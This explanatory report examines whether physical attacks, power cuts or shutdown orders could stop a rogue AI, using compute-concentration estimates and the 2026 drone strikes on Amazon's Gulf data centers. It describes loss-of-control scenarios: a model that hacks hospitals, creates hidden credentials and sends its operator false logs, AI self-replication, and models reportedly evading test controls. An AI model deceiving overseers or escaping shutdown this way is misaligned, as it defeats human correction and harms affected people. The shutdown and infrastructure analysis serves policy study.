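# Concentrated and dispersed AI compute under physical attack

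## What is being attacked when someone attacks an AI's computers?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised computer chips. The chips that run the most capable systems are mostly in data centers, large buildings filled with racks of machines and fitted with their own power and cooling equipment. Researchers and legislators have become interested in physical attacks on this hardware because of the possibility of a rogue AI, a system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users. People trying to stop a rogue AI might destroy its hardware or cut off its electricity or internet connection. Whether that would work depends on what the AI consists of, which machines hold it, and how much the attackers need to achieve.

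Policy researchers call the triggering event loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines this as a situation in which human oversight no longer restrains a general-purpose AI acting on its own, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, adopts the definition and gives an example. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on leased machines in a shared data center. Over several weeks the system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates login credentials that nobody has listed. It extracts payments disguised as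 consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer of the original model has no control over the machines.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation. Once people detect the problem, they can revoke the system's credentials and network access, have the developer shut the model down, have the data center's operator shut the building down, compel internet carriers to disconnect it, and finally cut it off from the electricity grid. Each step can fail. Copies may already be running outside the developer's control, the operator may refuse or be out of reach, and backup generators may keep the site running through a power cut. A capable system could also cause several of these failures itself by deceiving or coercing the people who would give the order. Destroying the hardware is not on the list, but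 it would come after the power cut and has the same target, the machines.

### What a running AI consists of

A trained model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights. In training, the developer passes enormous amounts of data through the model on many linked chips, and software adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the output. Inference is the use of the finished model. A machine loads the weights into its chips' memory, runs a request through them, and produces the answer piece by piece. An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, repeats this many times during one job. Compute is the capacity of AI chips, which analysts count in H100-equivalents (H100e), after a widely used Nvidia chip. Inference needs far less compute than training, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, many more places could run a given model than could have trained it, and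 those places tend to be smaller and harder to spot.

A copy of an AI's weights on a disk cannot plan, send a message or defend itself. Running it requires a machine with enough memory to hold the weights and chips fast enough to produce output at a useful speed. A person, a script or another AI that is already running must also start the program. A model's smallest host is the least hardware that can run it at a useful speed, and its size varies enormously between models.

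Arguments about unplugging AI often overlook the difference between a stored model and a running one. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens AI models to computer viruses and observes that they are "just files", which people can duplicate and store in countless places. This is true of the files, but even a thousand stored copies do nothing without a computer to run them. Any surviving copy can be used to restart the model, as long as someone or something can bring it to a suitable machine.

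The program that directs a model can also be moved without the model. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, considers agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw, which help a language model pursue long-term tasks. Small text files, around 50 kilobytes in all, define such an agent, whereas weight files are very large and hard to move. By default, the agent has no model of its own. In the post's discussion on the sister site LessWrong, early versions are expected to send their requests to one of the leading commercial models. Ten thousand copies on ten thousand laptops would then all stop working once the provider refused their requests or its data centers went offline. That changes as agents begin to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

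An AI also doesn't necessarily run on the computers it breaks into. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. An agent can do this remotely, so destroying the victim's servers would leave the agent's own hardware untouched.

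That hardware may be housed at sites of very different sizes. A campus is a group of data center buildings close together under one owner or operator. The largest owners, such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, divide their data centers into regions, each covering one area, and split each region into availability zones. They build the zones to fail separately, so that a fire or power fault in one doesn't shut down the others. But an enemy can hit several zones at once. Two of the three zones in Amazon's region in the United Arab Emirates went down together after Iranian drone strikes in March 2026, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*. Outside the hyperscalers, the hardware may be in regional data centers, company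 server rooms, individual rented machines, or computers and other devices in people's homes.

### Three aims of an attack

An attack on an AI's computers may aim to eradicate the AI, reduce its computing capacity, or halt training. The same attack can achieve one of these aims and fail at another.

Eradication means that no runnable copy remains, so missing even one is a failure. The attackers have to find every machine running the AI and every stored copy that could be moved to a machine able to run it, and destroy or secure them all faster than the AI can make more. The difficulty depends heavily on who held the weights before the attack. If the developer kept them private, a few companies may hold the copies and know where they all are, including backups. If the developer published them, eradication is hopeless from the start because an unknown number of people already have them.

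Suppose instead that a rogue AI runs 10,000 copies on 10,000 equal hosts, and an attack destroys 99 percent of the hosts. The attack has failed to eradicate the AI, but it has cut surviving capacity, the share of compute that remains, to 1 percent. The AI now has only 100 copies to carry out its break-ins or research. Attackers who want this result can ignore most small machines if a few large sites hold most of the AI's compute. But they have to stop the AI from renting or stealing replacements, and they have to know what it was using its copies for. The loss of capacity would badly weaken an operation against thousands of targets at once, but it might barely affect a single patient copy writing persuasive letters to one official. Copies that retreat to weaker machines will also work more slowly, which gives defenders time even if the number of copies does not fall.

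Training a frontier model takes a great many closely linked chips. To halt it, attackers would need to disable the sites that have those chips and prevent anyone from restoring or replacing the sites on the AI's behalf. They would not need to attack household devices. The surviving AI would keep its abilities, and could perhaps adjust its weights on modest hardware, but it would struggle to produce a much stronger successor. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that control over energy matters most where the dangerous activity depends on large, concentrated and visible infrastructure, and it lists frontier training runs first. The attack would fail if the successor is already finished, or if many scattered machines can share a training run.

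### Who could attack, and what they could reach

A state with long-range weapons can hit any site within range whose location it knows, including sites in other countries. In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centers, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and forced them offline. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as probably the first deliberate use of air strikes against data centers. Such weapons can't target machines that nobody has located, and a state could not bomb many household devices without bombing homes. Striking a foreign site also risks war with the host country. The state also has to know whose system it is fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that attribution emerged as a key need in an exercise where participants played a meeting of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack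 by rogue AI agents.

A government with legal power over data center owners can act against machines of any size without firing at them, if the machines are on its territory and it can identify their owner. Abroad, it needs the cooperation of other governments or companies. Even at home, its powers may work too slowly. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly, and that an order against an unwilling firm would realistically have to go through the courts.

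Several American bills would give the authorities or developers more means of shutting down AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The homeland security secretary could order a halt in a catastrophic emergency, whereas Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch mainly with the companies, as the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság explains in *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). On September 16 the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled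 by the super intelligences* that the British government has rejected calls for a kill switch. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when. Gulf News also points out that a company that stops its own AI service has not stopped every copy of the model elsewhere.

Civilians with simple means can reach the least hardware. They have no long-range weapons and no authority over owners, and Kahn notes that data centers have fences, controlled entrances and cameras to keep out spies and saboteurs on the ground. A group could reach one or two sites within travelling distance at most. Attacking them would not eradicate an AI running in several regions, and it would be a serious crime that endangered staff and cut off everyone else who relied on those sites. Civilians do control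 their own equipment, so the owner of an infected home computer can unplug it, but only if they know something is wrong.

### "An address" and "no single plug"

Public argument about this draws on two conflicting intuitions. The first is that destroying an AI's hardware would destroy the AI, and that the hardware of the strongest systems is bulky, expensive and hard to hide. Kahn writes that the cloud, which people talk about as though it were untouchable, runs on data centers, and those "have an address". Even writers who think shutdown would fail accept part of this view. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, agrees that today's most powerful AIs run in corporate data centers and not on their users' phones.

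The opposing intuition is that "there's no single plug to pull", as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Axios says that companies could switch off individual servers but that strong AI systems run across many computers. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a research post from the AI developer Anthropic, give the same warning about small models that might one day copy themselves between cheap household devices, with no central point to shut off. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that AI is on phones, on laptops and in data centers, and that one would have to find all of it first. Her remark fits AI as a whole better than one rogue system, since the model on a phone is usually a different and much smaller one.

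"Pulling the plug" on an AI covers two very different situations. In ordinary commercial use, a model already runs in many places. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, estimated that OpenAI would have had to turn off perhaps dozens of separate systems. Microsoft ran more of its own, and there were experimental copies that possibly nobody had catalogued. Missing one is a real danger, but each belongs to a company that can be asked to look for it. The situation is harder when the AI runs on machines whose owners don't know it is there. This assumes that the weights have already reached those machines and that the machines are good enough to run them.

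*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it could get out, and that by the time its operators noticed, it might have found refuge in another state's data center or be running smaller versions of itself on stolen computers. Colgan and colleagues confine their analysis to an AI that cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere, and concede that pulling the plug would probably fail against one that can. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes an AI that is or soon will be spread around the world, and therefore sets aside strikes on compute as hard to scale. Much of the disagreement about whether force would work comes from these different assumptions.

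An AI that tries to copy itself to other machines can fail. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests at Britain's AI Security Institute, divide the task into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up on new compute, and staying there for long periods. An open-weight model can skip the second part because its weights are already public. The five frontier models tested with RepliBench in 2025 managed many of the components but posed no credible threat of self-replication. In October 2026, however, Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could carry out the whole process in simplified tests. They expect small models to match that level by the end of the year if progress continues at its past rate. Their experiments demonstrate parts of the process under controlled conditions and do not mean that any AI has yet spread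 across the internet by itself, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax stresses in *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*. They also concern small models on cheap devices, and a frontier model would need far larger hosts. If a model's weights are still private, an attack on the few places that hold them might eradicate it, but once a copy has reached a working host elsewhere, the same attack could only reduce its capacity.

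## How concentrated is the world's AI compute?

How much capacity an attack could take away depends on how the world's AI chips are spread. Companies disclose only part of what they own, and even less about what is in each building, so the public figures are estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch keeps a list of large AI data centers, which its researchers examine site by site. It separately estimates, largely from financial reports, how many AI chips manufacturers have sold and who owns them. Calculating a site's share of the world's compute requires both sources, because the list covers only some of the chips and the sales estimates give a world total without locations.

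### Estimating a site's compute from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers use satellite images to estimate the number of chips at a site. They learn of sites from company announcements, news reports or local records, or notice them while looking for others. They count buildings with the same owner or operator as one site if the buildings are within about 10 kilometers of each other, so each entry on the list is roughly a campus.

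Chips turn their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat is usually outdoors. The researchers count the cooling units, estimate each unit's capacity from its size and fans, and convert the total into IT power, which is the electricity available only to the computing hardware. They divide that by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server's power, to get the number of chips. If they don't know which chips a site has, they assume the kinds its owner was buying about three months earlier. They convert the chip count to H100e by comparing the chips' rated speed with an H100's. They check their estimates against building permits and company statements. At one Google building in Nebraska, the cooling model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

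Epoch AI's researchers once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of the IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 1,000 MW therefore probably has between 700 and 1,400 MW. The compute estimates are less certain because they often also depend on a guess about the chips. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. Sites under 100 MW are harder to find, and Epoch mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

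The largest gap in the data is China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart made from Epoch's data, includes only three Chinese sites among its 86, which Globaia attributes to the limits of what open sources can verify. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e of compute and 170 MW of IT power. That was about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

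Satellite images reveal little about the chips inside a data center, as another Huawei site, at Wuhu, shows. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the list, records that on November 6, 2026, the researchers cut their estimate of the site's compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. They had revised their view of which chips were installed there, while their estimate of its power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

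Sales records give a rough idea of how much is missing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100e. The Horinger campus had about 19,000 H100e at the time, less than 2 percent of the Chinese total. The estimate excludes chips smuggled past American export controls and machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch thinks the smuggled chips may be significant, but far too few to close the gap with the American hyperscalers. Intelligence agencies presumably know more about Chinese sites than Epoch does, but public estimates of how much of the world's compute a state could destroy have to omit most of China's.

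### Why the tracked share tripled

When Epoch AI launched its list of frontier data centers in November 2025, it covered 13 large sites, all in the United States. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) put their compute at about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, around 15 percent of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the list had 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global compute. By November 30 it had 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

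The 15 percent and 44 percent figures describe how much Epoch had found at each date, and most of the threefold rise within a year comes from wider coverage rather than greater concentration. Many of the later entries were already running or under construction when Epoch was tracking only 13 sites. The researchers also apply a lower size threshold outside the United States to make the list less American.

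Compute at the largest AI site has grown about as fast as the world's total, and perhaps slightly faster, which is a much weaker trend toward concentration than the coverage figures suggest. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a little over threefold a year. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

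The share is also very uncertain. Epoch's estimate for early November 2026 was 45 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent. An attacker who destroyed every listed site would leave more than half of the world's AI compute intact if the share is 45 percent, and about a fifth if it is 78 percent. The unlisted hardware includes older large sites and Chinese ones as well as regional data centers, so it is not necessarily small or scattered.

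### What the five largest sites amount to

At the end of November 2026, Epoch's five largest sites by compute were also the five largest by power:

| Site | Owner of the chips | State | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 |
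| Prometheus | Meta | Ohio | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia | 769,000 | 636 |
| Together | | | 4,851,000 | 4,419 |

The world total for the same date is harder to get. Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but the stock has grown a great deal since then. Dividing the 4.85 million by that old total would give 24 percent, which is far too high. A rough total for November 2026 has to allow for eleven months of growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from that month that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the whole stock grew at that pace from the end of 2025, then by the end of November it came to

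20 million × 2.6^(11/12) ≈ 48 million H100e.

The five sites would hold about 10 percent of this.

Not all the chips that have been sold are running, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips once they have been delivered, and installing them takes weeks or months more. If chips go into service three months after their sale, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and with the same growth about 38 million would be running in November 2026. The five sites, for which Epoch counts only operating capacity, would then hold about 13 percent of running compute.

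Epoch's coverage estimate can be used to check this. The five sites have 4.4 of the 15.7 GW on the list, or 28 percent. If the listed sites hold 45 percent of the world's running compute, the five hold 28 percent of that, which is again about 13 percent. The coverage figure has a wide interval, so the result could be anywhere from 8 to 22 percent. The calculation also uses power as a proxy for compute, although New Carlisle gets noticeably less compute per megawatt than the other four. And the two methods are not fully independent, because Epoch also uses its chip sales data to estimate coverage. Still, by both methods, the five largest AI sites in the world hold roughly a tenth to an eighth of its AI compute.

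The ranking changes quickly. Three days earlier, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100e and a Google site in fifth place, with the top five totalling 4.36 million. Larger sites are under construction. Epoch expects the five largest planned sites, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, to reach about 9.1 GW of IT power between them by 2028, twice as much as today's five. The top five's share of the total will depend on how fast everyone else builds.

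Destroying the five sites would cause an economic loss of about $170 billion, at Epoch's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but would leave close to nine tenths of the world's AI compute intact. It would do much more harm to frontier training, which relies on sites like these.

### Northern Virginia, a hub for the cloud

Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026), by the property company CBRE, puts the region's inventory at 4,039.6 MW at the end of 2025. That was 37 percent more than a year earlier and nearly three times as much as Atlanta, the next largest North American market. Just 0.5 percent of it was vacant. These figures describe a rental market and cover data centers of all kinds, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch's figures for AI sites.

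Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) covers the data centers of 21 large cloud and internet companies. In August 2026, Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together had 17 percent of these companies' worldwide capacity. Northern Virginia ranks first, so its share is between 8.5 and 17 percent. The top twenty states and metropolitan areas held 60 percent, and the next twenty held another 19 percent. Each of these markets contains many separate sites, so a bomb would hit only one of them, but a fault on the regional grid can disturb many at once.

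A much larger figure, that 70 percent of the world's internet traffic passes through Northern Virginia, also circulates but has no sound source. Nobody meters all internet traffic, and people who repeat the figure usually cite no measurement. It may be a relic of the 1990s, when MAE-East, an exchange point in the area, carried a large part of the traffic on a far smaller internet. Today a film streamed in Germany or a message between two people in Shanghai would not normally pass through Virginia. Even CBRE, which promotes the region and calls it the "backbone of the world's cloud infrastructure," gives no share of traffic. A correct traffic figure would still reveal little about AI, since the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the data center.

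Virginia's lead disappears when one counts only large AI sites. The Energy Mag's *Mapping Out America’s AI Data Center Boom* (2026) reports 575 data centers of all kinds in Virginia and 410 in Texas. Epoch's list has 7 large AI sites in Virginia and 15 in Texas, and none of the five largest is in Virginia. Cloud hubs and AI training hubs developed to do different work. A cloud region runs websites, databases and business software for thousands of customers, who want quick responses and connections to many networks. Northern Virginia has excellent long-distance fiber and is close to major cloud and federal users. CBRE says cloud work is still the main cause of its growth, while developers in newer hubs are building for AI training. A training run needs an enormous amount of electricity in one place but has little need to be near anyone.

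An attack on Northern Virginia would therefore cause immense disruption to businesses and government, and a frontier AI might lose rather little.

### The move to Texas and the Midwest

Electricity is the main reason AI developers have built outside Northern Virginia. Colossus 2 alone has almost a third as much IT power as the region's entire data center inventory. Northern Virginia added just over 1 GW in 2025, a very good year, and that is about enough for one campus of this size. CBRE reports that land with power and planning permission has become exceptionally scarce there, that customers have already claimed 96 percent of the space due in 2026, and that the local utility now takes longer to connect new projects.

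John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, says that available power and the ability to overcome or work around residents' objections now heavily influence where companies build. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have slipped down the ranking because of local constraints, and Northern Virginia figures less prominently in new plans than it used to. Over the same year, capacity grew by 71 percent in Texas, compared with 36 percent worldwide. Indiana and Tennessee entered the top twenty markets, 15 of which are now American.

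Faster long-distance networks have made remote places more practical, according to CBRE. It says Nevada, Pennsylvania and Michigan are increasingly attractive because they offer land, easier permits and potentially power. On Epoch's list, Ohio has as many large AI sites as Virginia, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

AI compute in the United States now extends over a wider area than the old cloud hubs did, so a disaster in one region would affect a smaller share of it. But developers moved beyond those hubs to build bigger campuses, each of which puts more compute within reach of a single strike.

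### Five companies own most of it

Ownership is far more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, some 5 million H100e. The estimate relies on incomplete purchase data, but it compares the same five companies with a world total throughout, so it is much better evidence of growing concentration than the rising coverage of Epoch's site list.

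An attacker with bombs benefits when chips are concentrated in a few places, while a government with legal authority benefits when they belong to a few owners. An enemy trying to destroy Google's quarter of the world's AI compute would have to find and hit all the sites that hold it, in several countries. A government would have to persuade or compel only one company to switch it off. Orders to five American companies could in principle reach seven tenths of the world's AI compute, while destroying the five largest sites would remove perhaps an eighth. This assumes that the government has the power to give such orders quickly, which the Brown University researchers doubt.

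American hyperscalers often build abroad, and if the host government cooperates, stopping work at those sites by an order to the owner can be easier than striking them with a missile. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors or the firm that developed a site may own some of the hardware jointly with the technology company, so it may not be obvious who can give the instruction.

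The developer of a model often does not own or operate the machines it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it: 1.74 million H100e at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. Together, the five were using about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million running at the time. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

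A single developer's compute can be much more concentrated than the world's. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 550,000 H100e at its two sites in Memphis, roughly nine tenths of the compute it used. Anthropic had about 500,000 at New Carlisle, around two fifths of its total. If a rogue AI had still been confined to its developer's machines, an attack on one city or campus could have removed a large part of the AI's capacity while barely reducing the world's supply.

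Anthropic has since dispersed its compute. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and it expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google. Its models now run partly on hardware owned by SpaceX, a direct competitor. If Anthropic lost control of a model there, SpaceX could cut the power even if Anthropic's staff couldn't act.

Microsoft and Amazon also run OpenAI's models for their own cloud customers. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI probably leave out the hardware used for this, and including Microsoft's part might add about a quarter to the total.

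## What have strikes, fires and power faults done to data centers?

An attack on a site can take away no more compute than the site holds. How much the owners lose, and for how long, depends on the damage to the building and on whether they have copies of their data and spare machines elsewhere. Until 2026, nearly all the evidence came from accidents. Since March 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have attacked data centers. Some operators kept running from backup sites, while others permanently lost data.

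### The strikes on Amazon in the Gulf

On the afternoon of March 1, 2026, objects struck a data center in one of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) three availability zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces Amazon's status posts about what followed. Firefighters shut off the building's mains power and its backup generators, and Amazon had to wait for their permission to turn the power back on.

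The region kept working fairly well for the rest of that day. Amazon moved most services away from the damaged zone, and customers who already ran their programs in several zones noticed little. About 18 hours after the first strike, a second zone lost power. Nobody could then start new virtual machines (rented shares of a physical server) anywhere in the region, even though the third zone was still running. The storage and database services that many other services depend on failed much of the time, as did the web page where customers control their machines.

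In Bahrain, a drone strike near another Amazon data center damaged it. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) reported that by March 3 the war had disrupted at least 25 Amazon services and degraded another 34. According to The Stack, Amazon took nearly 36 hours to confirm that drones were responsible. Until then, outsiders had little information beyond references to "objects" and a "localized power issue".

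Much of the harm came after the impacts, and a burning data center can lose machines that no drone hit. Amazon said that fire suppression had caused water damage in some places, in addition to the structural damage and power loss. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) also lists shock waves and broken cooling systems.

On March 2 Amazon expected repairs to take at least a day, but by April 30 it expected them to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. By then it had also stopped billing customers for the affected services. Another Iranian strike, on April 1, started a fire at an Amazon facility in Bahrain, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they were targeting data centers that supported enemy military and intelligence operations, according to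 News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, and the whole region went offline.

On September 15, Amazon announced that it had run out of ways to recover data and resources held only in Bahrain or only in the first Emirati zone the drones hit. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers in Bahrain had moved their work before the region went down. Amazon is still working on the other two Emirati zones, including the one that kept running in March.

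Amazon's customers in the Gulf moved their services to its data centers in Europe, the United States and Asia. The delivery companies Careem and Talabat and several financial apps were soon working again, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news site that had to move its own website and restore missing data from local systems. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down at that point. Several other Emirati banks also had outages, but it was unclear whether these were linked to the damage at Amazon, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*.

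### Why the loss of a second zone was so much worse

Amazon designed S3, its main file storage service, to survive the complete loss of one zone. S3 kept working normally after the first strike and began to fail when the second zone lost power.

A simplified design shows why data spread across three zones can survive the loss of one zone but not two. Suppose the software cuts each file into two halves, A and B, and computes a third piece, A+B, from which it can recover either half if it has the other. It stores one piece in each zone. Any two pieces are enough to rebuild the file, but one is not. Together, the three pieces take up one and a half times the size of the file. A full copy in every zone would survive the loss of two zones, but would take up three times the size of the file.

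Many databases keep a copy in each of three zones and accept a change only when two copies confirm it, so that a zone cut off from the others can't start a conflicting record. If two zones fail, the database can't accept changes, even if the remaining copy is complete.

Engineers accept these limits because unrelated accidents rarely coincide. If three zones each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being down on a given day, at least two would be down together on about three days in a million (3 × 0.001²). That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy is trying to hit several zones. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

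Amazon restored some functions without repairing the buildings. By March 3 it had changed S3's software so that customers could store and retrieve new files, but many older files remained unavailable until engineers could restore the damaged equipment.

An AI model may be easier to preserve than a cloud database. Each working host needs a complete set of weights, so one intact host in the surviving zone could keep answering requests without agreement from the others.

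### Fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon

Accidental fires have destroyed data in much the same way. In March 2021 a fire gutted one of four data center buildings at the French cloud company OVHcloud's Strasbourg site and damaged part of another. Firefighters needed about three hours to get the electricity cut off. OVHcloud also had to keep the two undamaged buildings switched off, and it took weeks to bring the surviving servers back. The monitoring firm Netcraft estimated that 3.6 million websites went offline.

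Customers with copies of their data in another city could restart their services there. Facepunch Studios, which makes the online game *Rust*, had no such copies for its European servers and lost their data permanently. Some customers had paid for backups that OVHcloud kept in the same building as the originals. In 2023 a commercial court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to compensate one of these customers.

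On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery started a fire at South Korea's government data center in Daejeon that lasted about 22 hours. The fire destroyed 96 government systems, and the shutdown of the center stopped many more. Officials first counted 647 affected systems and later corrected the number to 709, including postal banking and online identity services. Two weeks after the fire, well under half were working, and the last came back in December.

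The worst loss was G-Drive, where about 125,000 civil servants stored their work files. It held 858 terabytes, and officials said it had been too large to back up elsewhere. The weights of a large open-weight model take up on the order of one terabyte, so an AI's owner, or the AI itself, could keep a copy in another city far more easily, though the machines needed to run it would be harder to replace.

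### Sixty data centers leave the grid together

Sites miles apart can fail at once if they depend on the same thing, which is known as shared failure. One example occurred on July 10, 2024, in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Protective equipment failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic attempts to restore the line made the local voltage drop six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. *Incident Review*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reports that about 1,500 MW of data center demand disappeared from the grid. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 separate data center loads, ranging from 2 to 85 MW.

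The data centers' own controls, not the utility, had disconnected them by switching them to backup power, which keeps the computers running through such disturbances. Batteries or flywheels take over immediately and, if necessary, supply the site until diesel generators start. Some sites return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. At others, the controls count the disturbances and, after several in quick succession, keep the site on backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours because those sites had to be reconnected this way.

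Grid operators have to keep supply and demand constantly in balance. They had long planned for the sudden loss of a big power station, but not for the loss of so much demand at once. Losing demand pushes up frequency and voltage, and if either rises too far, it can damage equipment or set off further disconnections. NERC found that neither had reached a worrying level that evening, although operators had to bring the voltage down. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* makes the event sound more dangerous than it was. NERC was still alarmed, because data centers were growing so fast that the next such loss could be much larger.

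On July 22, 2026, a power line fault in Northern Virginia led to the loss of about 3,800 MW of demand, nearly 4 percent of the total served by PJM, the region's grid operator. The first data centers to disconnect caused the voltage to rise, which made a second group disconnect. PJM took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits and reported no significant effect on reliability. Six days before the fault, federal regulators had ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to write enforceable standards for large computing loads, but PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through such faults until 2027.

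These events suggest that cutting off a region's electricity would not immediately stop its AI systems. They also suggest that data centers abruptly switching to their own generators might endanger everyone else's power supply.

### A software failure that spread from Virginia

On October 20, 2025, Amazon's Northern Virginia region failed with no damage to its machines. According to Amazon, two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the entry for DynamoDB, an important database service, from the directory that programs use to find it, so other software could no longer reach the database. Amazon repaired the entry in about three hours. By then the system that starts new virtual machines, which relied on DynamoDB, had fallen behind, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

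The disruption affected Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, British banks and many others. Amazon warned that customers with machines in other regions might also be unable to update user permissions, because that worldwide service relied on systems in Virginia, a dependence that a map of data centers would not have shown.

An AI that rents machines in five countries could have the same weakness if the machines all rely on one login system or database. If each host holds its own copy of the weights and can work alone, losing the shared service might stop the AI from starting new copies but leave existing ones running.

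### The 2021 plot against an Amazon data center

In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia. A member of the public had reported his posts on a militia forum, and the explosives he collected from an undercover agent were fake. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

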